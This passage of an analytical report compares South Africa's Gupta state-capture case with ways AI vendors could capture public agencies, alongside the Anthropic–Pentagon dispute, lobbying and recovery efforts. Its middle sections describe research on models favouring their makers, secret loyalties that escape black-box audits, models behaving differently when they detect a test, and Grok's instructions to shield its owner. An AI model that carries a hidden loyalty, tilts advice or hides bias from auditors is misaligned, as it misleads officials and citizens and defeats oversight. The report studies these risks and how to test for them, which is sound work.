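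The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. The majority held that this law covers a supplier who might manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

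The majority's answer to the kill-switch argument also applies to other AI vendors. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training whenever it makes a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. A manufacturer cannot easily change a locomotive after a railway buys it, but an agency that wants up-to-date AI has to let the vendor keep changing how the product works.

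Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

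The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it. For now the second designation stands and the Pentagon uses other companies' models. A win for Anthropic would remove the designation but not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

### Policy made by contract

Goodwin and Salem argue that the dispute exposed a larger change in how governments make policy. Agencies buy AI to provide general "intelligence" rather than to perform a fixed task, so its uses can expand without a new decision. Officials also tend to trust its recommendations, even when they know it may be wrong. How an agency configures and uses the system therefore increasingly determines policy in practice, and the agency makes those choices largely through procurement.

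Procurement is less open than rule-making. An American agency that wants to issue a regulation normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Career civil servants do most of this work and can object to an unlawful proposal. Political appointees can dominate a contract negotiation more easily, and the public may see the terms only after both sides have signed, if at all.

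The Pentagon case supports part of this argument. Within a few weeks, three sets of contract terms had addressed military AI and domestic surveillance. The January memorandum required terms allowing any lawful use, Anthropic's contract prohibited surveillance, and OpenAI signed a replacement deal that it later had to amend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Neither Congress nor the public had a formal part in any of these negotiations.

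But the case does not show that procurement displaced public rule-making, because the law exempts military functions and matters relating to public contracts from the requirement to invite public comment. Even before AI, the Pentagon would have decided most questions about weapons and intelligence tools internally. Two courts also reviewed Hegseth's decision, and one overturned part of it, although Goodwin and Salem describe the outcome as left to the "unreviewable discretion" of a cabinet secretary and corporate executives.

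The argument is more convincing for civilian agencies. A benefits office that used to publish its grounds for investigating claimants might buy a system that gives each claim a risk score. A manager and the vendor might then agree that investigators will look at every claim that scores above 70. That threshold would affect claimants as a published rule does, but they would have had no chance to object to it. To show that this shift is common, researchers would need to find policies that agencies once made through public rules and now set in contracts or software settings.

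Goodwin and Salem want Congress to restrict particular military uses of AI and to pay for AI expertise in the civil service. They point out that Congress has already limited purchases from certain Chinese companies, and that agencies then wrote detailed rules to carry out the law. Procurement can therefore be used to apply public policy as well as to avoid it.

### Horizon

Even without AI, a public body can give a supplier's software too much authority. From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. It was supplied by ICL, which became part of the Japanese company Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon made some branches appear short of money. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and demanded the missing sums from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches.

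Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. A sub-postmaster could see only one branch's accounts and had little chance of finding a fault in the software. The law made this worse, because English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely.

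In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu could change Post Office branch accounts remotely and that errors in its Horizon software had caused false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the resulting convictions of sub-postmasters. Despite the scandal, the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025 because the replacement was years late.

A vendor's product can cause serious harm without the vendor capturing the agency that uses it, so harm alone is not evidence of capture. In the Horizon case, Fujitsu benefited from keeping its contract, and its employees gave evidence that helped to convict innocent people. But the Post Office decided whom to prosecute and had its own reasons to defend the system, including money and its reputation. There is no good evidence that Fujitsu controlled those decisions. The Post Office lost control in a different sense,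 because it stopped questioning the software's output and treated it as fact.

### The objection that dependence is not capture

*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, tries to connect privatisation with state capture. It describes a loop in which a government outsources work and becomes dependent on the supplier, which gains political leverage and uses it to win more outsourced work. Späth and Molinero Junior warn that this could gradually lead to state capture. They also accept that the two are distinct, since privatisation moves tasks into private hands while capture moves decisions.

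The weak point in the loop is the assumption that an agency's dependence gives the vendor leverage. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic during a war, yet Anthropic could not make it accept two restrictions and lost it as a customer. A vendor may have more success with a weaker agency or a less public demand, but dependence alone is not evidence that a vendor has tried to use it as leverage.

A vendor's refusal to do something does not amount to capture. Anthropic's restrictions limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, but they were written into the contract, and the Pentagon remained free to look for another supplier. It would have been different if Anthropic had secretly decided which targets Maven ranked highest, or had threatened to withdraw and thereby obtained a procurement rule that shut out its competitors.

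To show that a vendor had captured an agency, investigators would need evidence that the vendor had controlled a particular decision. An overpriced contract renewal would show only lock-in, and a policy that followed the vendor's advice would show only influence. Internal messages might show that officials had rejected a proposal on its merits, then adopted it because the vendor threatened to withdraw a service they could not replace. If the vendor had steered officials through the AI system's answers, the messages might contain no sign of pressure, and investigators would have to examine the system.

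## How a vendor could turn dependence into control

An AI vendor whose customer cannot easily leave still needs a way to control what that customer decides. The vendor could shape the laws and policies that apply to it, or tilt the advice its product gives officials. Someone inside or outside the company could also give the product a hidden loyalty, a concealed tendency to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Companies' attempts to shape the rules are largely on the public record, but researchers know hidden loyalties mainly from models they built to study them.

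### Shaping the rules

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies could capture their regulators. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on capture. The mechanisms include lobbying, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do.

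The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The experts had collected 25 of them, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The two researchers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' own articles but in 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, so the choice of articles clearly affected the results. The categories are also broad. A company that complains in public about unfair rules counts as using a capture mechanism even if regulators ignore the complaint. Birhane and colleagues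 do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any law. Investigators can use their list to decide what to look for, but not to show that AI companies control their regulators.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture more strictly, requiring both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public interest. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

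Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what people usually mean when they accuse an AI company of regulatory capture. The experts also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. If they cannot agree on what the public interest requires, it will often be hard to say that a policy harms it.

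Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and on what terms. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Dependence makes the problem worse, because a government that has lost its own experts has to get much of its information about AI from the companies it might regulate, and those companies can choose what to leave out.

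Companies have spent much more on lobbying since those interviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though Meta also lobbies about social media. These figures don't measure how often the lobbying succeeds.

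Larger sums went into the congressional elections of November 2026. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money. Many of the donations went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of $79 million, but it counts what AI super PACs spent on 68 races rather than what donors gave.

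The money came from two networks that want different rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

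Leading the Future's biggest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. The loss is weak evidence that the industry does not control American politics, because only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where money can hardly change who wins, so its purpose was more likely to gain the goodwill of someone certain to be in Congress. Lawmakers who saw what Bores faced may also decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and election results would not reveal that.

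Some of the money was also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

There is strong evidence that AI companies try to shape the rules and reasonable evidence that they have some influence. There is only weak evidence that any one company or alliance controls the rules, because the biggest spenders work against each other and often lose.

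### Tilting the advice

A vendor whose product advises officials may be able to influence their decisions without changing any rule. Suppose a housing office asks an AI system to summarise 200 applications and list the 20 most urgent. Officials still make the decisions, but they will probably read the other 180 files less carefully, if at all. The ranking therefore affects who gets a home, and so does anything the summaries leave out. Default settings matter too, because busy staff rarely change them. The vendor can also update the model so that the same application gets a different ranking next month, without changing the product's name or appearance.

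A small bias is hard to notice in daily use. A procurement office might use an AI system to compare pairs of equally good bids, where one bid in each pair comes from a partner of the vendor. A fair system would choose the partner about 50 per cent of the time, and a slightly biased one might do so 55 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05), so 55 wins for the partner could easily be due to chance. Over 10,000 test comparisons, chance typically moves it by only half a percentage point, so a result of 55 per cent would be clear evidence of bias. An agency could find the bias in a day by deliberately testing the system, but would almost certainly miss it if it only reviewed a few files a month.

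Finke and Casper (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Corporate Loyalty*. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of the companies' models to discuss them, using 25 differently worded requests. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. From these scores, they estimated each company's "partiality", allowing for the fact that some models are kinder than others and some stories are worse than others.

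| Invented favourability scores, from 0 to 1 | Stories about company A | Stories about other companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's models | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Other companies' models | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Company A's partiality is the difference between the two gaps, 0.15. In the actual test, partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no evidence of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. One of the most extreme answers came from xAI's Grok. It was given a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and was asked how the user should treat xAI, which Musk founded. Grok replied that no change was needed and praised the company's transparency.

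An official deciding whether to renew a vendor's contract after a bad incident might ask the vendor's own product a very similar question. The measured effects are small for most companies, though, and for each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial. This could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

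Asking an AI system whether it is biased is a poor way to find out. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to choose between activities at random and found that they favoured some over others. If a model picks its preferred activity with probability *p*, the estimated share of biased choices is 2(*p* − 0.5), so a model that picks it 55 per cent of the time has an estimated 10 per cent of biased choices. The models rarely acknowledged the bias and usually described the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness.

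People often follow biased AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about social media's effect on society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both their posts and their opinions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models also changed how participants allocated resources, a task closer to an official's work. But it notes that results on bias in co-writing are mixed. In a German study, students who used AI suggestions did not pick up any gender bias, perhaps because the suggestions contained no significant bias.

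Many users make little effort to correct what AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs expressing their views on political questions and were told to edit them until they were accurate. They edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and mostly lightly. The AI had worked from their own ratings, notes or drafts, so some probably left the text alone because it was already accurate.

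Officials might be more careful than volunteers in an experiment, because they have training and may have to defend their decisions, but less careful if they have 60 cases to finish by the evening. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that caseworkers may approve a system's recommendations without thinking the case through, even when their job is to check them. Many officials are already exposed to such advice. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a figure of 64 per cent for the share of American federal employees who use AI daily or several times a week.

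There is good evidence that some models favour their makers, at least when writing about them, and that biased AI can change people's judgements. But the experiments studied these effects separately, and none followed real officials to see whether a vendor gained from their decisions. They suggest that a vendor could influence officials through its model's advice, but do not show that this has happened.

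### Hidden loyalties

A biased model does not necessarily have a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's undisclosed and intentionally caused tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. Finke and Casper could not tell whether anyone had intended the bias they measured. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation, or it might have caused the bias by accident, for example by training on documents in which employees praise the company. The model might also have developed the bias by itself.

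*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lends some support to the idea that models favour their makers by accident. In word-association tests, models linked good qualities with their own company and its chief executive. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's product, its preference shifted to the competitor. A company that wanted lasting loyalty would be unlikely to train its model to favour whichever company it was told had made it.

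Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-enabled coups* why deliberately building a loyalty into an AI system would be dangerous. Seizing power illegally has always required help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. If AI systems take over much of that work, whoever controls them will need fewer people to agree. A system with a hidden loyalty could do its job properly for years and still serve someone else when an important decision came up.

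Their main subject is a sudden seizure of power, possibly with military force. But the same loyalty could serve someone who wants to capture a state gradually, for contracts or favourable rules. It might even be more useful for that, because a series of small favours is much less conspicuous than a coup.

A senior figure at an AI company would be best placed to install a secret loyalty in a model. A summary of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a chief executive could use the company's most capable AI to create loyalties that nobody else could detect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) adds that a model might also secretly serve hostile states or other powerful actors. The vendor could therefore be a victim too, and an agency that found a secret loyalty in its vendor's product would still have to establish whom it served. Kwon and colleagues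 also point out in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* that the incentive to interfere grows as AI takes on more responsibilities.

Experts disagree on how soon this could become a practical problem. Banerjee and Aarne think that a general political bias is fairly easy to detect with ordinary tests. They judge that current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf in many different circumstances, but may soon acquire both. A judgement like this can go out of date within months. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already create simpler loyalties that escape "black-box" auditing, in which testers see only a model's answers.

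Access to a model's internal workings should help, but Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences, including such inspection, seriously underdeveloped. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers from two Claude models that contained some suspicion of being tested, all about news from after the models' training. A clean test result therefore makes a hidden loyalty less likely but doesn't rule it out.

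Grok provides the nearest real examples. In early 2025 users discovered that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change but said that an employee had made it without approval. That July, users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. In both cases the product favoured its owner without its users being told, but outsiders found the problem quickly because the instructions were easy to obtain and Grok displayed its searches. xAI changed the product after each discovery.

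The laboratory work shows that hidden loyalties are technically possible and that auditors can miss them. The evidence that anyone has used a hidden loyalty to influence a government is very weak and consists mainly of reasons why someone might want to.

### The Gupta case and its possible AI counterpart

Each main step of the South African case has a plausible counterpart in an agency that depends on AI.

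| Step | South Africa | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The president and his ministers put allies of the Gupta enterprise in charge of Transnet and Eskom. | An agency adopts a model that then advises on thousands of decisions. |
| Contracts | Suppliers charged inflated prices and paid kickbacks. | A locked-in agency overpays, or the model favours products linked to the vendor. |
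| Weakened checks | SARS broke up the units that investigated tax evasion and smuggling. | Experts leave, and auditors rely on the same model as the officials they audit. |
| Concealment | Front companies and false invoices hid who received the money and why. | Commercial secrecy and plausible reasons for each answer hide the tilt. |
| Private gain | At least R15.5 billion reached the Gupta enterprise. | The vendor gets more contracts, lighter regulation or a higher share price. |

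Choosing an AI model resembles choosing a chief executive, because either choice affects many later decisions without anyone having to influence each one. But Brian Molefe could sign Transnet's contracts himself, whereas if an AI system only gives advice, an official still has to act on its advice. The resemblance is closer when an agency lets the system approve payments or reject applications by itself.

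A vendor using AI to gain control would need far fewer accomplices than the Guptas did. The Gupta enterprise relied on ministers, directors, financial advisers and the owners of front companies, and any of them could refuse or talk. Mcebisi Jonas did both, and whistleblowers such as Mosilo Mothepu came forward with evidence. Officials who followed a deliberately biased model's advice would have nothing to reveal, since they would believe they had made the decisions on the merits. Only the people who had biased the model would know, and they would probably work for the vendor rather than the state.

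A model is much easier to test than a person. An auditor can give a model the same two bids 1,000 times, with the companies' names swapped in half of the runs, and see whether the name changes the result. Nobody could have tested Molefe's choice between T-Systems and Neotel that way. AI systems can also log every question and answer, which is a far fuller record than the Commission had of conversations at the Guptas' house.

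The logs help only if investigators can get them. If the vendor stores them and the contract gives the agency no right to see them, the agency is like Neotel's auditor, who could examine Neotel's accounts but not those of Homix. Tests can also depend on the vendor's cooperation. An auditor who tests this month's version learns little about the version that ranked last year's applications, unless the vendor has kept it and will make it available.

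The restructuring that weakened oversight at SARS was deliberate. Tom Moyane ordered it, using a plan that Bain had drawn up for him. An agency that adopts AI may lose its experts unintentionally, because nobody replaces them when they retire. This could damage oversight just as much, but it would not be evidence that anyone was trying to capture the agency.

Private gain is the hardest step to prove. Homix had no evident business of its own, so a payment to it was suspicious in itself. An AI vendor provides a real service, and any benefit from biased advice would arrive as ordinary revenue. There might be no kickback to trace through the banks, so investigators would have to show that the agency would have decided differently without the bias, and that the vendor knew about the bias or caused it.

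### Would competitors or governments stop it?

Competition is one reason to doubt that a single vendor could gain control. An agency that distrusts one company's model can consult another's, and Finke and Casper's results suggest that some companies' models are less partial than others. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have also been funding opposite sides in politics.

But competition protects customers only against faults they can detect, and an agency would need a large test to detect a slight bias. Competition also protects an agency less if it cannot afford to switch vendors. Neotel's experience showed that competition did not prevent dishonest dealing over Transnet's telecommunications contract. AI companies could also agree on some matters while competing on others. For example, they all gain if governments spend more on AI.

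Governments can also coerce vendors, as the Pentagon did when it cut off Anthropic. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that a state can restrict or promote an AI company, and that a company can undermine or strengthen a state. The paper lists many means of coercion, including fines, export controls and limits on access to computing power.

This is a good argument that AI vendors are not about to overpower the American government. It is less reassuring about a town council, which has none of these powers. Even a powerful government will punish only a vendor it suspects. South Africa's government could have cancelled Transnet's contracts at any time, but the people with the authority to cancel them were complicit or did not know enough.

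Because a government has power over its vendors, the captor could also be a politician. A president already has legal authority over public agencies and would need only a compliant supplier. Davidson and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, because a head of state could deploy military AI that was loyal to him personally. The president would not need to hide anything about the model if the law allowed him to give it orders.

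This objection is convincing. It fits the view of Bhorat and colleagues that Zuma was the patron of the South African network and the Guptas were brokers. An AI vendor might act as the Guptas did, providing the means and taking a share of the benefits, or as Bain did at SARS, where the consultants wanted fees and Moyane wanted control. The vendor might even be acting unwillingly, since a government that can ruin a company can also force it to change its product. Anyone investigating a biased system in a public agency should therefore find out what ministers asked for as well as what the vendor wanted.

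The last objection is that all this remains hypothetical. None of the studies discussed here documents an AI vendor secretly controlling a public agency's decisions for its own benefit. The Grok incidents involved a public chatbot, and the election spending was mostly visible.

The absence of known cases is some evidence against capture by AI vendors, but not proof, because successful concealment would produce the same absence. In South Africa, credible signs such as Fikile Mbalula's story about Ajay Gupta appeared long before there was proof. The studies of AI contain no comparable account from an official or a vendor's employee. Capture by an AI vendor is therefore best treated as a risk that agencies can test for, rather than as something that is probably already happening.

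### Losing control without a captor

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it. The argument is about society as a whole, but it also applies to government. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. People who do this work can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI does most of it, governments lose a practical reason to consider what people want, even if elections continue.

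Competition could drive this process without any plan. A ministry that lets AI decide cases may work faster and more cheaply than one that insists on human judgement, so other ministries feel pressure to copy it. Each change may look sensible to the officials who approve it. Over time, fewer people understand how the ministry reaches its decisions, and the changes become harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers may use their wealth to obtain laws that suit them.

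This would not be state capture, because no narrow group would be in control. Some companies would still profit, but a company can profit from a change it did not cause. The Post Office's unquestioning trust in Horizon is a small example of control weakening in this way.

The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Governments still employ millions of people, and voters can remove leaders who ignore them. Officials can take work back from AI, although this gets harder as the people who know how to do it leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe a long-term tendency, and the evidence on dependence is too recent to show whether it will continue.

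The two problems could look much the same to an investigator at first, because in both, officials might be unable to explain a decision or change the system that produced it. The pattern of errors could help to tell them apart. If a benefits system makes mistakes that favour nobody in particular, it is more likely that the agency has stopped checking it. If the mistakes repeatedly help the same company or politician, and continue after staff report them, the investigator has reason to look for a captor.

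## Undoing capture and guarding against it

Undoing state capture involves removing the captors, punishing them, recovering the money and rebuilding the institutions. South Africa removed most of the captors within about a year. It has recovered part of the money, but it has not convicted the Guptas or any of the politicians closest to them. SARS has largely recovered, Eskom has improved and Transnet is still struggling.

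### Removing the captors

Most of the network's allies lost their posts in 2018. Eskom got a new board in January, and Anoj Singh and Matshela Koko left the company within weeks. Zuma resigned in February, and the Gupta brothers left the country around the same time. Transnet got a new board in May and dismissed Siyabonga Gama in October. Ramaphosa suspended Tom Moyane from SARS in March and dismissed him in November.

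Removal was quick because the new president and his ministers had the same powers of appointment that Zuma had used. A later president could use those powers to bring the old network back, so removal alone does not give lasting protection.

Removal also went less far in politics than in the state companies. The Commission made adverse findings about five people who were then members of the national executive. Ramaphosa said in March 2024 that he would wait for the police and prosecutors before acting against them. PARI's *Independent Assessment for the National Anti-Corruption Advisory Council* (2025) calls this "both inappropriate and unnecessary", because the constitution and the ministers' ethics code let him act without a criminal verdict. A president does not need proof of a crime to decide that someone should not be a minister, though Ramaphosa has a point that a commission's findings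 are not proof of guilt.

Zuma now leads a new party, uMkhonto weSizwe, which won almost 15 per cent of the vote in May 2024. Brian Molefe and Gama became members of parliament for it that August. People whom the Commission wanted investigated have therefore had a say over the laws and budgets of the investigators. The party's success is not capture, because voters chose it in a free election.

### Few convictions

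The Commission made 218 recommendations for criminal investigation. According to PARI, in March 2025 ten were finished, 35 were in court and 111 were under active investigation. Another 35 had stalled for reasons such as extradition requests, and nobody had opened an investigation into 17. The ten finished matters include acquittals and abandoned investigations. The Presidency's *Significant progress made in implementing State Capture Commission recommendations* (2025) counted only four cases with guilty verdicts.

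The most important conviction so far of people from the Guptas' own businesses came in October 2026. The High Court convicted two directors, Ronica Ragavan and Pushpaveni Ugeshni Govender, and three companies, Tegeta, Optimum Coal Mine and Koornfontein Mines, of fraud and money laundering. Trusts had held R107.5 million to restore the land around the two mines after mining ended. *Gupta-linked mine executives convicted of over R107.5m rehabilitation funds* (Bega, 2026) reports that the money was used instead for other purposes, including paying mining contractors and securing a loan. *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed arguments on the sentence from 1 December to 2027.

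The sum is about 0.7 per cent of the R15.5 billion that reached the Gupta enterprise. The case was also probably easier to prove than most. The trusts' money had one permitted purpose, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had bribed a minister or rigged a tender.

The case over Nulane, the company that charged the Free State R25 million for a farming study, has had to start again. In April 2023 Judge Nompumelelo Gusha acquitted all the accused and called the police investigation a "comedy of errors of the millennium". The Supreme Court of Appeal reinstated the case in June 2025, and the accused failed to get the Constitutional Court to overturn that ruling. OFM's *ConCourt blow for accused as Nulane state capture case returns* reports that eight of them, including Iqbal Sharma, appeared in court in June 2026. *Nulane corruption case revived* (Patel, 2026) reports that they were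 back in court in late October, 15 years after the payments.

Prosecutors have also succeeded against people outside the Gupta family's circle. In August 2026 a court convicted Michael Lomas, a former contractor, and the businessman Hudson Kgomoeswana over corruption at Eskom's Kusile power station (SAnews, *Eskom Welcomes Kusile Corruption Convictions*, 2026). In November a court ordered Angelo Agrizzi, a former executive of the state contractor Bosasa, to pay R1.66 billion, according to *Agrizzi ordered to pay R1.66bn in landmark Bosasa corruption confiscation case* (Patel, 2026). Agrizzi took part in Bosasa's bribery and later described it to the Commission. The order is larger than most of the settlements with foreign companies, but the state still has to collect the money.

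Zuma has been to prison once since he left office, for about two months in 2021. The sentence was for defying a Constitutional Court order to return to the Commission, not for anything the Commission found.

### The Guptas in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in June 2022 at South Africa's request. A court in Dubai refused to extradite them in February 2023, and the South African government learned of this only weeks later. South Africa's justice minister said the court had found a problem with the arrest warrant for fraud and corruption. On the money-laundering charge, the minister said, the court had held that the UAE also had jurisdiction, which allowed it to refuse extradition under the two countries' treaty.

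The UAE has since sent other wanted people home. allAfrica's *SA's Gupta Extradition Flop Now Dulls UAE's Shiny Approach* (2026) cites Daniel Kinahan, an alleged Irish cartel boss extradited in August 2026. This suggests that the quality of South Africa's request, or its relations with the UAE, may have mattered more than a general reluctance to extradite. But the UAE has tightened its approach since 2023, so a similar request might do better today. Britain extradited Lomas to South Africa in 2024, which shows that South African prosecutors can succeed abroad.

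In September 2026, Andy Mothibi, who had become chief prosecutor early that year, said that the pursuit of the Guptas was continuing (Njilo, 2026, *‘No one is immune’*). As long as they stay away, a court can try their associates but not the Guptas themselves, whom the Commission considered the main private beneficiaries.

### Money recovered and money lost

By March 2025 the state had recovered about R10.9 billion, up from R2.9 billion in October 2022. How good this recovery looks depends heavily on which loss it is compared with.

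| Measure of loss | Amount | R10.9 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Kickbacks the Commission traced | R8.1 billion | 135% |
| Money received by the Gupta enterprise | At least R15.5 billion | 70% |
| Tainted spending | R57.3 billion | 19% |
| Ministers' rough estimate of the economic cost | R500 billion | 2% |

The 70 per cent figure is misleading because most of the recovered money did not come from the Guptas. The Presidency lists R2.55 billion from ABB, a Swiss engineering company that worked at Kusile, R1.16 billion from SAP and R1.12 billion from McKinsey. These three settlements make up 44 per cent of the money recovered. The recoveries also cover networks that the Commission's three totals leave out. The state got a lot of money from companies that wanted to clear their names, but the Gupta enterprise may have kept much of what it received.

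McKinsey and SAP settled in 2024 as part of joint deals with American authorities, and South Africa received the money without years of litigation. A company that settles usually has to cooperate, so prosecutors may get evidence against individuals. But a large company can treat the payment as a business cost, and the settlement itself doesn't send anyone to prison.

The government has frozen another R10.6 billion in assets, which it will keep only if it wins in court. SARS separately collected R4.8 billion in unpaid tax from people named in the Commission's report. Recoveries may be slowing. The prosecutors' Asset Forfeiture Unit had recovered R8 billion of the total by March 2025 and R8.3 billion by September 2026, according to SAnews' *SIU, AFU successes underscore government's anti-corruption stance* (2026). Of that, R3.68 billion went to victims and R4.6 billion to a government account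 for criminal assets.

Bain had already repaid its SARS fees with interest. The National Treasury then banned the firm from state contracts from September 2022 to September 2032. Losing a government's business for a decade may well hurt a consultancy more than repaying R217 million. But the ban came almost four years after Nugent's final report, and Bain was free to bid for public work in the meantime.

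### SARS, Eskom and Transnet

SARS has recovered best. Edward Kieswetter, who became commissioner in 2019, brought back a dedicated unit for large businesses and rehired some of the people Moyane had driven out. In 2024/25 SARS collected about R1.86 trillion, almost R9 billion more than the Treasury's latest estimate. That is encouraging after four years of shortfalls, but comparing revenue with a forecast is no better a way to judge Kieswetter than it was to judge Moyane. The law also still leaves SARS exposed to capture. As of July 2025, the government had not finished amending the SARS Act in response to Nugent's report, which had called for a more open way of choosing the commissioner.

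Eskom got much worse before it got better. It cut customers' power on 329 days in the year to March 2024 and on 13 days the following year, when it also made a profit of R16 billion, its first in eight years. Better maintenance helped, but so did private solar power and a government promise to take over more than R200 billion of Eskom's debt. Some of the trouble predated the Guptas, since Eskom was already short of generating capacity in 2008.

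Transnet's railways carried 226 million tonnes of freight in 2017/18 but less than 150 million in 2022/23. In 2024/25 they carried 160 million, so only about 14 per cent of the lost traffic had returned, and Transnet was relying on government guarantees to borrow. Cable theft, poor maintenance and the locomotive contracts each caused part of the decline. Transnet's legal dispute with the Chinese manufacturer interrupted the supply of spare parts, and hundreds of locomotives stood idle. Because Transnet could not easily get parts elsewhere, lock-in limited even its attempt to undo a corrupt purchase.

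### New laws and a missing agency

Ramaphosa promised 60 actions in response to the Commission. By March 2025 the government rated 48 per cent of them complete or nearly complete, 23 per cent on track and 29 per cent delayed. Parliament had made the corruption directorate of the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA) permanent, made it a crime for companies to fail to prevent bribery by their associates, and split the State Security Agency back into two services. These are real changes, but the percentages give a minor amendment the same weight as a new investigating body.

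The Commission's main proposal on contracts was an independent Public Procurement Anti-Corruption Agency. It would have analysed tenders continuously and intervened when it saw a suspicious pattern, before the money was paid out. It might have flagged Transnet's purchases without tenders.

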